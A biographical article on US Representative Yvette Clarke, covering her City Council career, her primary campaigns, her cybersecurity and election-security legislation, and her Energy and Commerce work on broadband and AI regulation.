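# Yvette Clarke: from the New York City Council to the House Energy and Commerce Committee

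## How did Yvette Clarke get from the New York City Council to Congress?

Yvette Diane Clarke (born November 21, 1964) is an American Democratic politician. She served on the New York City Council from 2002 to 2006, in a seat her mother had held. She has served in the US House of Representatives since January 2007 and represents New York's 9th congressional district, which is entirely in Brooklyn. She has also chaired the Congressional Black Caucus since January 2025. She won an eleventh House term in November 2026.

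In Congress, Clarke has worked on cybersecurity, election security and, since 2019, bills about algorithms and deepfakes (audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not). The fate of those bills depended heavily on House committees.

### How a bill moves through the House

Any member of the House can introduce a bill. The Speaker, who presides over the chamber and comes from the majority party, then refers it to the committee that handles its subject. A bill about the Department of Homeland Security goes to the Homeland Security Committee, and a bill about consumer protection goes to Energy and Commerce. The committee can hold hearings on the bill, amend it and send it to the full House for a vote. It can also take no action, and most bills get no further. A bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year Congress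 expires, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it in the next Congress and wait for a new referral. Sponsors often look for a senator to introduce a matching bill, called a companion bill, so that both chambers can work on the proposal at once.

The majority party supplies the chair of every committee. Committees divide into subcommittees, whose chairs decide which hearings to hold and which bills to take up. The senior member from the other party, called the ranking member, can question witnesses and speak for the minority but does not set the agenda. If a chair's party loses its majority in an election, the chair can become a ranking member, with far less power.

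Democrats controlled the House from 2007 to 2011 and from 2019 to 2023, so by January 2027 Clarke will have spent eight years in the majority and twelve in the minority. Democrats won back the majority in the November 2026 elections. The Boston public broadcaster GBH reported in *Jeffries, Clark to make history as next House leaders* (2026) that Hakeem Jeffries, whose Brooklyn district adjoins Clarke's, will be the next Speaker and Katherine Clark of Massachusetts will be majority leader.

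### Work before elected office

Clarke grew up in Flatbush, in central Brooklyn, the daughter of Jamaican immigrants. She won a scholarship to Oberlin College in Ohio and studied there from 1982 to 1986. One summer during college, she interned in the Washington office of Major Owens, the Democrat who then represented much of central Brooklyn in the House. She later told *Roll Call*, a newspaper that covers Congress, that she had worked on legislation on trade between the United States and the Caribbean. She ran against Owens in her first campaign for Congress.

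Early in her career, Clarke was a child care specialist and family day care coordinator at the Erasmus Neighborhood Federation in Brooklyn, according to Vote Smart, which compiles records on candidates and officeholders. Her work there included training residents to look after the children of working parents. From 1989 to 1991 she was an assistant to Velmanette Montgomery, a state senator from Brooklyn. She spent 1992 and 1993 as an executive assistant at the New York State Workers' Compensation Board, which handles claims from people injured at work. She also worked as executive assistant to Barbara Clark, a state assemblywoman from Queens.

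Clarke's last jobs before politics were in economic development. She was director of business development at the Bronx Overall Economic Development Corporation, and she became the second director of the Bronx part of the New York City Empowerment Zone. The federal empowerment zone programme of the 1990s offered grants and tax incentives to draw employers into poor urban areas. The job taught her something about how public money reaches small firms, a subject she dealt with again on the Council.

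### The City Council, 2002 to 2006

Una Clarke, Yvette Clarke's mother, represented the Council's 40th district from January 1992 to December 2001, when the city's term limits obliged her to leave. Her daughter won the open seat in 2001 and took office on January 1, 2002. Yvette Clarke's official biography, issued by her congressional office in May 2025, describes this as the first time a daughter had succeeded her mother on the Council. The family name presumably helped with voters whom Una Clarke had represented for a decade, though it did not protect the family when they sought a seat in Congress.

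On the Council, Clarke chaired the Committee on Contracts, which oversees how the city buys goods and services. It covers the rules agencies follow when they seek bids, the Procurement Policy Board that writes those rules, and the mayor's office that supervises contracting. These contracts involve a lot of money because New York pays outside firms and charities for everything from road repairs to day care. Clarke also sat on the committees for education, health, land use, and fire and criminal justice services, among others, and co-chaired the Council's Women's Caucus.

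The Contracts Committee's remit included city contracts for firms owned by women or members of minority groups. The main law on the subject in that period was Local Law 129 of 2005, which set goals for the share of certain contracts below $1 million that should go to such firms. Clarke was on the Council when the law passed, but her official biography does not credit her with it or any other local law.

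The biography highlights three resolutions that Clarke cosponsored. One opposed the war in Iraq, another called for a national moratorium on the death penalty, and the third criticised the USA PATRIOT Act, the October 2001 federal law that widened the government's surveillance powers and its access to private records. A Council resolution on a federal matter is a non-binding statement of opinion, and a cosponsor only adds her name, so the three are weak evidence of what Clarke achieved on the Council. They are better evidence of her views. She kept to at least her view of the PATRIOT Act, voting in Congress against extending some of its provisions during Barack Obama's presidency.

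### Two campaigns for Major Owens's seat

Before Yvette Clarke ran for Congress, Una Clarke challenged Owens in the 2000 Democratic primary for the 11th district and lost. Owens was an African American born in the South, while Una Clarke came from Jamaica and had a base among Brooklyn's growing Caribbean population. That August, *The New York Times* headlined its article on the race "Bitter Primary Contest Hits Ethnic Nerve Among Blacks".

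Yvette Clarke ran against Owens herself in 2004, while she was still on the Council. Owens won by 45.4% to 28.9%, but the result was less comfortable for him than the gap suggests, since more than half of the voters chose someone else. He decided not to run again, and Clarke announced that she would. Owens later described the successive campaigns by mother and daughter as "[a] stab in the back".

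His retirement left an open seat in a district so heavily Democratic that the primary would decide the election. In the September 12, 2006 primary, Clarke ran against David Yassky, a fellow member of the City Council; Carl Andrews, a state senator; and Christopher Owens, the congressman's son. She won with 31.2% of the vote.

That is a plurality, meaning the most votes but less than half of the total. New York holds no runoff in congressional primaries, so the leader wins the nomination, and in a field of four a candidate can win with just over a quarter of the vote. Almost seven in ten Democrats who voted preferred one of Clarke's rivals. Her share was only 2.3 points higher than when she lost two years earlier, but Major Owens, who took 45% in that race, was no longer running, and no other candidate came close to that share.

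The arithmetic mattered more because Clarke, Andrews and Christopher Owens were Black and Yassky was white. The seat's history went back to the 1960s, when Black residents of Brooklyn sued over maps that split Bedford-Stuyvesant, a large Black neighbourhood, among several congressional districts. After the districts were redrawn, Shirley Chisholm won a Brooklyn seat in 1968 and became the first Black woman in Congress. Major Owens succeeded her in 1983. By then the Voting Rights Act of 1965 governed how New York could draw such districts. The Act forbids maps that dilute the votes of racial minorities, and in 2006 it also required federal approval for any change to district lines in Brooklyn.

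Press coverage of the 2006 primary focused on the chance that Black voters would split among several candidates, allowing Yassky to win a seat with this history on a minority of the vote. Some Black politicians, including Major Owens, objected to his running at all. They had no legal grounds for keeping him out, because the Voting Rights Act protects minority voters' ability to elect the candidate they prefer but doesn't reserve seats for candidates of any race. Their objection was political, about what the district was for, and the practical remedy was for some of the Black candidates to withdraw.

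N. Nick Perry, a member of the State Assembly who shared Clarke's Caribbean background, left the congressional race in May 2006. Some observers thought his departure improved her chances because the two had been competing for the same community's votes. That is easy to believe, since she won the primary with only 31.2% of the vote, although nobody knows where Perry's supporters went. Two days after the primary, *The New York Times* printed a profile of Clarke headlined "In Her Mother's Footsteps, and Now in Shirley Chisholm's, Too". In November she defeated the Republican, Stephen Finger, with 89% of the vote.

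The campaign also produced a dispute about her education. In August 2006 *Crain's New York Business* and the *Daily News* reported that her Oberlin transcripts indicated she had not graduated, contrary to her campaign literature. Clarke first said she had thought she had enough credits, then said she had completed the degree with courses at Medgar Evers College in Brooklyn. In 2011 she suggested she still planned to finish it through independent projects. Her official biography of May 2025 and Vote Smart both call her an Oberlin graduate, but neither gives a graduation date.

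### Holding the seat

Clarke's district changed from the 11th to the 9th in 2013 but kept most of its voters. New York had lost two House seats after the 2010 census, and the new map broke up the old 9th, a largely white area of southern Brooklyn and Queens that Anthony Weiner had represented. The new 9th took in most of Clarke's old district and much of Midwood. About 41% of its residents today are Black and 32% are white. The Cook Political Report rates it D+22, meaning that it has voted roughly 22 points more Democratic than the country as a whole in recent presidential elections.

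In such a place a Republican is no threat, and the table below shows how wide her margins in general elections have been.

| Year | Main opponent | Clarke's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Daniel Cavanagh | 89.5% |
| 2016 | Alan Bellone | 92.4% |
| 2018 | Lutchi Gayot | 89.3% |
| 2020 | Constantin Jean-Pierre | 83.1% |
| 2022 | Menachem Raitport | 81.3% |
| 2024 | Menachem Raitport | 74.3% |
| 2026 | Joel Anabilah-Azumah | 80–90% (incomplete count) |

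Clarke's vote share fell between 2016 and 2024, and part of that decline was shared by her party. Hillary Clinton won 79% of the district's presidential vote in 2016, and Kamala Harris won 69% in 2024. Clarke still ran about five points ahead of Harris that year. She was unopposed in the Democratic primary, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Yvette Clarke wins re-election to US House of Representatives* (2024).

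Clarke's main electoral challenges have come from other Democrats. The first challenger after redistricting, the lawyer Sylvia Kinard, gave her little trouble, and Clarke won the 2012 primary with 88.3% of the vote. But in June 2018, after eleven years in Congress, she nearly lost to Adem Bunkeddeko, a first-time candidate who criticized how little of her legislation had become law. Clarke won with 51.9%, a margin of about four points. Only two candidates ran this time, so a divided field did not explain her low share.

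Bunkeddeko ran again in 2020, in another crowded field that included Chaim Deutsch, a member of the City Council, and Isiah James, an army veteran and member of the Democratic Socialists of America. The morning after the vote, Brooklyn Eagle's *Clarke has huge lead over Bunkeddeko; challenger awaits absentee ballots* (2020) put Clarke at 62.2%, with almost all of the voting machines reported. That count excluded absentee ballots, which were unusually numerous in the first summer of the pandemic, so it is a poor measure of her final margin. Clarke had more than 37,000 votes in that early count, and she kept the nomination.

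In the primary of June 23, 2026, left-wing challengers unseated Democratic incumbents in New York City's 10th and 13th districts, and another left-wing candidate won the open 7th. Clarke faced Michael Goldfarb and Joshua Bristol. By early June she had raised about $894,000, nearly three times as much as Goldfarb. She had 66.6% of the vote in the early returns reported in Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaica-linked Wes Moore, Yvette Clarke win primary races to contest November polls* (2026), and 68.4% in a fuller count, or 30,723 of 44,885 votes. Goldfarb finished with 15.4% and Bristol with 14.9%.

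Clarke carried most precincts in that vote and did best in East Flatbush, where she lived. Goldfarb won a number of precincts in Borough Park and Midwood, largely with the votes of Hasidic Jews. Bristol drew almost as many votes as Goldfarb and did best in Flatbush and Crown Heights, but his support was spread too thinly to win any precinct. Neither man came close to building the kind of opposition that Bunkeddeko had in 2018.

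Clarke easily won the general election on November 3, 2026. Her opponent, Joel Anabilah-Azumah, owns a bus company and had run against her twice before on minor-party lines, winning less than 0.5% of the vote each time. This time he had the Republican and Conservative nominations. Two days after the election, with 87% of the count reported, Clarke had between 80% and 90% of the vote, well above her share in 2024.

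## What did she do on the Homeland Security Committee, and how did election security enter her work?

Clarke joined the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in January 2007, her first month in Congress. She served until January 2015 and again from January 2019 to January 2025, about fourteen years in all.

| Years | House Democrats | Clarke's position on the committee |
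|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | Majority | Member |
| 2009–2011 | Majority | Chair, Subcommittee on Emerging Threats, Cybersecurity, and Science and Technology |
| 2011–2015 | Minority | Ranking member, Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Infrastructure Protection, and Security Technologies |
| 2015–2019 | Minority | Not a member |
| 2019–2021 | Majority | Member |
| 2021–2023 | Majority | Chair, Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Infrastructure Protection, and Innovation |
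| 2023–2025 | Minority | Member |

Clarke had little background in cybersecurity when she first became a subcommittee chair. A March 2008 roster from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2008) lists her on the subcommittees for transportation security and for management, investigations and oversight. Eleven months later, she was chairing the subcommittee that covered computer networks.

Clarke's break from the Homeland Security Committee began when she moved to Energy and Commerce. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Welcomes New Democratic Members and Subcommittee Ranking Members* (2015) does not list her among the committee's Democrats, and Cedric Richmond of Louisiana took over her cybersecurity post. The Congressional Record's *Electing Members to Certain Standing Committees of the House of Representatives* (2025) does not list her on Homeland Security either,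 which marks the end of her second period on the committee.

### The watch-list bill

Clarke's first notable bill on the committee dealt with people the government mistook for terrorists. Airlines and federal agencies checked names against terrorist watch lists, the best known of which is the No Fly List. By early 2009 the main list had more than 1.1 million entries. Clarke told the House that an entry for "A. Smith" could hold up any Al Smith who tried to board a plane (Congressional Record, 2009). The same problem affected port workers who needed identity cards and foreigners who applied for visas.

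Americans could already ask DHS to clear their names, and more than 32,000 had done so since February 2007. But the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, shared its list of cleared people only with airlines, so border officers could still stop someone the TSA had cleared.

Clarke's Fair, Accurate, Secure, and Timely (FAST) Redress Act would have created a single appeals office for all of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The office would have sent one cleared list to every agency that used a watch list, and DHS staff would have had to consider it when assessing a person. The bill also required DHS to encrypt the data, tell Congress how many appeals succeeded and failed, and publish a privacy impact assessment, a study of how the system would handle personal information. Clarke later built her main bill on algorithms around a broader kind of impact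 assessment.

The House passed the bill without opposition in June 2008, but the Senate did not act on it. Clarke reintroduced it in January 2009, and the House passed it again on February 3, by 413 to 3. ProPublica's *H.R.559* lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the last action. Democrats controlled the Senate both times, so Republican control cannot explain why the bill stalled.

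In *House Passes Bill Providing Redress For Those Erroneously Placed On Watch Lists*, the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the House vote, but its counsel Timothy Sparapani objected that "the burden of correcting the error still remains on the victim". He wanted the government to remove from the lists everyone for whom it lacked credible evidence of terrorist ties. His criticism was fair, because a cleared list helps travellers whose names resemble listed ones but does little to stop agencies from adding the wrong people.

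### A cautious first term as chair

The subcommittee that Clarke took over in February 2009 also dealt with pandemic influenza, bioterrorism and the detection of nuclear material. She gave its first two hearings to cybersecurity, and planned to examine the financial sector and the electric grid. But that November she told Chabrow (2009), in *House IT Security Panel Chair Reluctant to Codify Cyber Aide*, that she was "hesitant to rush into a whole lot of legislating around cybersecurity". Some colleagues wanted a law creating a senior, Senate-confirmed cybersecurity official. Clarke preferred to wait until President Obama had appointed a White House coordinator and then see what was missing.

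She gave her reasons the following spring in an interview, *A House insider's view of U.S. cybersecurity policy* (Bain, 2010). She said that the threat changed faster than Congress could legislate, and that companies had warned her that badly drafted rules would hold back innovation and commerce. She thought security standards might be the closest Congress could usefully come to regulation. In the meantime, she had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study subjects including critical infrastructure protection and smart grid security.

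Her own major cybersecurity bill of that term, the International Cybercrime Reporting and Cooperation Act, focused on foreign governments. Introduced on March 25, 2010, it would have required the president to report every year on cybercrime in other countries. The president would also have named "countries of cyber concern", where attacks were common and the authorities did too little about them, and agreed on a plan with each. A country that missed its targets could lose American export financing, trade preferences or new foreign aid, though the president could waive the requirement for a plan if that served the national interest. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Orrin Hatch of Utah sponsored the companion bill.

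Clarke's chairmanship gave her no control over this proposal. As LegiScan's *US HB4962* shows, the House referred it to the committees on Foreign Affairs, Ways and Means, and Financial Services, because its penalties concerned aid, trade and lending. The chair and ranking member of Homeland Security cosponsored the bill but had no control over it either. It never left committee. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks supporters attacked the websites of MasterCard, Visa and PayPal, Clarke and Gillibrand held a press event to promote their plan, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *As Cyberattacks Over Wikileaks Grows, Gillibrand, Clarke Call On U.S. To Launch* (2010). Only three weeks of that Congress remained, and Republicans had already won control of the next House.

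### The workforce bill

Clarke had more success in the minority. In September 2013 she introduced the Homeland Security Cybersecurity Boots-on-the-Ground Act to address the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) trouble hiring and keeping cybersecurity staff. The bill would have required DHS to classify its cybersecurity jobs, assess its workforce every year, and write a recruitment strategy with a five-year plan and a ten-year projection of its needs. It would also have let DHS set pay and hire outside the normal civil service process, much as the Defense Department does for its civilian intelligence staff.

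As ranking member, she needed the help of Patrick Meehan, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the subcommittee, and he cosponsored the bill. His subcommittee approved it the day after she introduced it. The House passed it 395 to 8 in July 2014, but it died in a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB3107*.

Parts of it survived in two other bills, which President Obama signed on December 18, 2014. Clarke has a strong claim to the first, the Cybersecurity Workforce Assessment Act. Meehan sponsored it, but Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, told the House that Clarke had written the workforce language, in a debate in the Congressional Record (2014). The texts are consistent with his account, since her bill and the law both include the five-year plan, the ten-year projection and a study of paying students' tuition in return for work at DHS. Unlike her bill, the law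 limits the yearly assessments to a few years and omits a check on the training of contractors.

Her claim to the second law is weaker. The Border Patrol Agent Pay Reform Act contained the special hiring powers, and Clarke said on the floor that it included "important parts" of her bill. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) traced those provisions to the Cybersecurity Workforce Recruitment and Retention Act of 2014, a separate bill that sought much the same powers as hers. DHS did not open its new cybersecurity hiring system under these powers until November 2021.

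### How elections came under the subcommittee

Election security became part of the committee's work while Clarke was not serving on it. During the 2016 campaign, Russian hackers stole Democratic Party emails and probed state voter registration systems. In January 2017, DHS designated election infrastructure (the voter rolls, voting machines, counting systems and networks used to run an election) as critical infrastructure, like power and water systems. States could then get priority help from DHS, such as scans of their networks for weaknesses. They still ran their own elections, and DHS gained no power to give them orders.

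In November 2018 Congress turned the part of DHS that did this work into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The subcommittee that oversaw CISA also oversaw most of the federal government's technical help to election officials. Clarke became the subcommittee's chair in February 2021, less than three months after President Trump fired CISA's director, Christopher Krebs. The agency had publicly contradicted false claims about the security of the 2020 vote.

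In the statement on her appointment from the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2021), she looked beyond hacking and argued that the spread of false information through technology and social media "threatens the integrity of democratic institutions". This is an early sign of the concern behind her later work on deepfakes, but her subcommittee had authority over DHS and its programmes, not social media companies.

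Election Day in 2020 passed with fewer security incidents than officials expected, but in The Hill's *New cyber panel chair zeros in on election security, SolarWinds hack*, Clarke warned against treating that as a reason to stop spending. She wanted more investment in election systems and more openness with the public about how they worked. She also wanted to rebuild CISA, where several other senior officials had come under White House pressure to leave, and her priorities included recruitment, retention and morale. About a year later, on January 20, 2022, her subcommittee held a hearing on threats to election infrastructure and voter confidence.

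CISA has since lost much of the capacity she wanted to build. In early 2025 it stopped funding a national information-sharing centre for election offices, and about 1,000 workers have left the agency, according to CyberScoop. Clarke no longer sits on the committee that oversees it. Delia Ramirez of Illinois is now the senior House Democrat on cybersecurity.

### Grants for states and localities

State and local governments run American elections, as well as schools, hospitals and water systems, often with few security staff. Clarke told The Hill that they "tend to be the most vulnerable" part of the country's infrastructure. In the previous Congress, before Clarke became chair, Richmond had sponsored the State and Local Cybersecurity Improvement Act, a proposal to help them with grants of $400 million a year.

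As chair, Clarke could use hearings to build support for a new version. Her first, on May 5, 2021, was about ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment to release them. The witnesses included Krebs and the president of the association of state chief information officers, Clarke recalled in *A Whole-of-Government Approach to Combatting Ransomware* (2021). Two days after the hearing, a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the East Coast. On May 12, committee members reintroduced the grant bill, now at $500 million a year, according to MeriTalk SLG, a trade publication on state and local technology. Clarke sponsored the bill, and the House passed it in July.

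The programme became law that November inside the $1.2 trillion Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, in a part that kept the title of Clarke's bill. Congress provided $1 billion over four years, an average of $250 million a year, or half of what the House bill had proposed. The money came in uneven amounts:

| Fiscal year | Federal money | State's minimum share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $200 million | 10% |
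| 2023 | $400 million | 20% |
| 2024 | $300 million | 30% |
| 2025 | $100 million | 40% |

To qualify, a state needs a cybersecurity plan approved by CISA. It must pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, and at least 25% of the total must benefit rural areas. The rising state share was meant to get states used to paying for this work themselves. The programme's authority expired in September 2025. Congress revived it that November for less than three months, without another round of multi-year funding.

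### Mandatory reporting of cyber incidents

Clarke's other main project as chair was a new obligation on private companies, the kind of law she had been wary of in 2010. The SolarWinds hack changed the debate. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter the networks of several federal departments. The government learned of this because FireEye, a private security firm, discovered that it had also been hacked and chose to disclose it. At a hearing on September 1, 2021, Clarke spoke of "how lucky we were" that FireEye had come forward (Clarke 2021, *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*). Without that disclosure, the hackers might have remained in the networks for much longer.

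The hearing was about what the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, in *NEXT WEEK* (2021), called "her draft bipartisan bill". The bill would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA, which could then warn others about the same method of attack. Industry witnesses praised it, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. One likely reason is that it barred CISA from demanding a report sooner than 72 hours after a company confirmed an incident, while a rival Senate proposal set a limit of 24 hours.

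The House included Clarke's text in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left incident reporting out of the final version in December 2021. She and John Katko, the committee's senior Republican, made it a priority for 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, raising fears of cyberattacks on American companies, and on March 15 President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act as part of a large spending law.

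The Act gives a company 72 hours to report a serious incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA can issue a subpoena to a company that fails to report. Clarke was one of the law's main authors. Her bill included the 72-hour period, but the rule on ransom payments came from a Senate bill by Gary Peters of Michigan and Rob Portman of Ohio.

None of these duties binds a company until CISA issues a final rule that defines who must report and what counts as a serious incident. Its proposed rule of April 2024 would have covered about 316,000 organisations, and business groups complained that this was far too many. CISA missed the law's October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

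### The dispute over her output

In the 2018 primary, which he nearly won, Adem Bunkeddeko argued that Clarke had turned very little legislation into law. Her Homeland Security record up to then gives his argument a good deal of support. None of her watch-list, cybercrime and workforce bills had become law under its own number. Clarke had spent most of those years in the minority, which partly excuses her record, but the watch-list and cybercrime bills both stalled while Democrats controlled the House and the Senate.

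The best evidence in her favor in 2018 was the workforce language in the 2014 laws, which is easy to overlook because other members sponsored the bills. Published measures of a legislator's work have the same problem. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, run by scholars at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, scores members of Congress by how far their bills advance and how important those bills are. In the original version of the score, only a bill's sponsor gets credit. For 2014, Clarke would get credit for a bill that passed the House, while Meehan would get credit for the law that contained her text.

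Her two most important measures came after that primary, and they make Bunkeddeko's complaint much harder to sustain. Counting only the laws she sponsored would still miss both. The infrastructure law was formally a bill by Peter DeFazio of Oregon, and the spending law that carried incident reporting began as a Hakeem Jeffries bill about Haiti.

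## What has she done on the Energy and Commerce Committee?

Clarke joined the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2015, and it has been her only committee since she left Homeland Security in January 2025. Energy and Commerce dates from 1795 and claims the broadest jurisdiction of any committee in Congress that writes the laws behind federal programmes. It mainly covers telecommunications, consumer protection, health, energy and the environment.

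Most disputes about technology companies fall under at least one of those headings. The committee oversees the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and broadband networks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive products and careless handling of personal data. Health care includes medical uses of AI, and energy includes the electricity that data centres consume. In September 2026, the environment subcommittee discussed data centres at a hearing on drinking water systems. The main exceptions are criminal law, copyright and civil rights statutes, which the Judiciary Committee handles, and federal elections, which the House Administration Committee handles.

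### Her posts

When Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, Clarke became vice chair of the full committee. A vice chair presides when the chair is away, but the chair, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, still controlled the agenda. Vice chairs often just stand in for the chair. At a hearing in May 2025, for example, the Republican vice chair, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, read a statement for the chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who was busy at another committee.

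Clarke has been ranking member of the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations since January 2025. The subcommittee examines agencies and companies across the full committee's jurisdiction but does not normally write legislation. In a statement on her appointment, Yvette Clarke's office (2025) promised that she would hold "every agency, department, and program under our jurisdiction accountable".

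In the minority, Clarke has few ways to do that. She cannot compel anyone to appear, and officials can ignore her letters. According to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *E&C Democrats Press Wright on False Testimony Ahead of Tomorrow's Court Deadline* (2026), the committee's senior Democrats wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright a second time in October 2026 because he had not answered their first letter. In the second letter, they accused him and other officials of giving Congress false testimony.

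Clarke's campaign also lists her on two subcommittees that do handle bills. Communications and Technology covers broadband and the airwaves. Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade covers the FTC, privacy and most consumer questions about AI.

### Broadband and the media

Clarke's main cause in telecommunications has been the Affordable Connectivity Program, which Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law with $14.2 billion. It took up to $30 a month off a low-income household's internet bill, or up to $75 on tribal land, and more than 23 million households joined. In January 2024, with the money running out, Clarke introduced a bill to add $7 billion. More than half of the House cosponsored it, but the Republican leadership never brought it to a vote, and the discounts ended that June.

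She tried again in May 2025, when the committee was writing its part of the Republicans' tax and spending bill. Under the bill, the government would auction radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry wireless signals, and Pallone said the auctions would bring in an estimated $88 billion. Clarke proposed spending some of the proceeds on a new broadband affordability programme. According to *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), a summary of the debate, Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, replied that the old programme had been a temporary pandemic measure with high levels of waste and fraud. He also pointed to Lifeline, an older federal subsidy, and warned that the auction money would eventually run out.

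Lifeline is a poor substitute, since its standard discount is only $9.25 a month. Hudson's argument about the auctions was stronger, because a one-time sale cannot pay for a permanent subsidy, and a fixed sum had already run out once. The committee rejected Clarke's amendment by 24 votes to 29 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Full Committee Markup*, 2025).

Her campaign also credits her with the $42.5 billion that the infrastructure law provided for building broadband networks. This claim is hard to assess because the campaign does not identify a bill or amendment of hers that produced the money. The programme was a major part of a law that many members negotiated.

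Clarke presents internet access as a matter of racial equality as well as price. Her official biography describes her as working to ensure that new technology does not leave communities of color behind. The Affordable Connectivity Program selected households mainly by income, so her civil rights argument concerned its effects: when prices rise, poorer households, which are disproportionately Black and Latino, are more likely to go without a service they need for school, work and medical appointments.

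She has pursued the same theme through two caucuses, informal groups of members with no power over bills. They let her draw attention to a subject without a committee chair's permission. She formed the Multicultural Media Caucus to address diversity in media, telecommunications and technology companies, including among their owners and employees. She also co-chairs the Smart Cities Caucus, which promotes using sensors, data and networks in running local services.

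### The attempt to halt state AI laws

Clarke spent the rest of 2025 opposing a proposal in the same spending bill. The text, which Guthrie released on May 11, would stop states and cities from enforcing laws on AI for ten years. It also covered "automated decision systems", a broad term for software that helps decide things like who gets a job or a loan. Such software is the main target of Clarke's own bill on algorithms.

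Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a similar pause a year earlier (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). He modelled it on a 1998 law that temporarily barred new taxes on internet access. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was the proposal's main defender in committee. He said that nobody thought AI should go unregulated, but that regulating it was Congress's job, and that he expected a federal law to replace the pause well before ten years were up. Pallone moved to delete the pause. Clarke spoke in support of his amendment, which failed, again by 24 to 29.

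A week later, on May 21, the commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. Clarke told her colleagues they should have held it before the vote, and called a ten-year pause "wildly irresponsible" when the technology was changing so fast. She argued that state laws were the only protection consumers had until Congress acted, and that Republicans had offered nothing to replace them. She asked Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, why a federal privacy law mattered to AI. Kak said it would limit the personal data companies could collect and reuse, and make it harder for the largest firms to entrench themselves by buying up data.

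Republicans focused mostly on small companies and China, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's official record of the hearing, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). In his statement, Guthrie counted more than 1,000 state AI bills since January and warned that start-ups could not afford to follow 50 sets of rules. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee, said that existing consumer protection laws already applied to AI and that heavy regulation could give China the lead.

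Both sides overstated their case. Bilirakis was right that older laws apply to AI, so Clarke was wrong to call state AI laws the "only recourse". But those older laws mostly let people seek a remedy after a harm, while states such as Colorado had begun to require disclosures and risk checks beforehand. Guthrie's figure counted proposals. Clarke later said that 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025. That is still a burden for a small firm selling nationwide, though a much smaller one than 1,000 suggests.

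Her account of the privacy debate was also incomplete. She blamed Republicans for blocking a federal law, and Republican leaders did stop a bipartisan bill in 2024. But Bilirakis pointed out at the hearing that Democratic leaders had kept an earlier privacy bill from a floor vote when they controlled the House. One reason was that the bill would have overridden California's law, so Democrats had already disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones.

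Clarke and Obernolte had both served on the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024. Its report said that overriding state laws had benefits and drawbacks, recommended a study, and advised Congress to define precisely what it was overriding. Guthrie's text was far less precise than that. The House passed a narrower version 215 to 214 on May 22, with an exception for state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause.

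The idea returned that autumn, when Republicans considered adding it to the annual defence bill. Clarke wrote to the Armed Services committees to object, and her office listed 43 Democratic colleagues who had signed with her. Congress left the provision out. Her letter may have helped, but the Senate vote in July suggests that Republican opposition mattered more.

On December 11, 2025, at a committee session on 18 bills about children's safety online, Clarke urged her colleagues to "get over this preemption fad," referring to federal efforts to override state laws. She asked instead for a federal privacy standard and a fully staffed FTC. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too onerous. The order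 involved both of Clarke's main concerns on the committee, AI and broadband.

### Hearings on chatbots and biology

Clarke's subcommittee held a hearing on illegal robocalls in June 2025. She said in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) that phone scams had cost Americans more than $25 billion in 2023.

Joyce, who chairs the subcommittee, called a hearing on AI chatbots for November 18. He and Clarke raised similar concerns. Joyce warned that chatbots built to hold a user's attention could affirm harmful beliefs, including suicidal thoughts, and that people were confiding in them without the confidentiality a therapist owes a patient. Clarke spoke of young people growing dependent on "companion bots" and of "AI psychosis", a new term for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot.

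Joyce and Clarke differed over what the government should do. Joyce put his hopes in an FTC inquiry into seven chatbot companies and wanted to balance safety against the benefits of innovation, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Joyce Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations Hearing*. Clarke wanted more safety data and more money for the agencies that enforce the law, and said Congress should not take companies at their word. She still called the hearing a step in the right direction. Other Democrats were more critical, because reports of the defence bill plan were circulating that week. Miller (2025), in *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws*, quoted Pallone as saying there was no reason to stop states from regulating AI's harms.

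Clarke was much more partisan at a December 17 hearing on AI and biology. Joyce, a physician, spoke of faster drug discovery and asked whether safeguards were keeping up. Clarke devoted most of her statement to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accusing him of cutting his department's staff, lying about vaccines and failing to contain measles. She said Republicans had refused to call him to testify about the outbreak and had dismissed as unnecessary 23 Democratic amendments meant to commit the committee to overseeing him.

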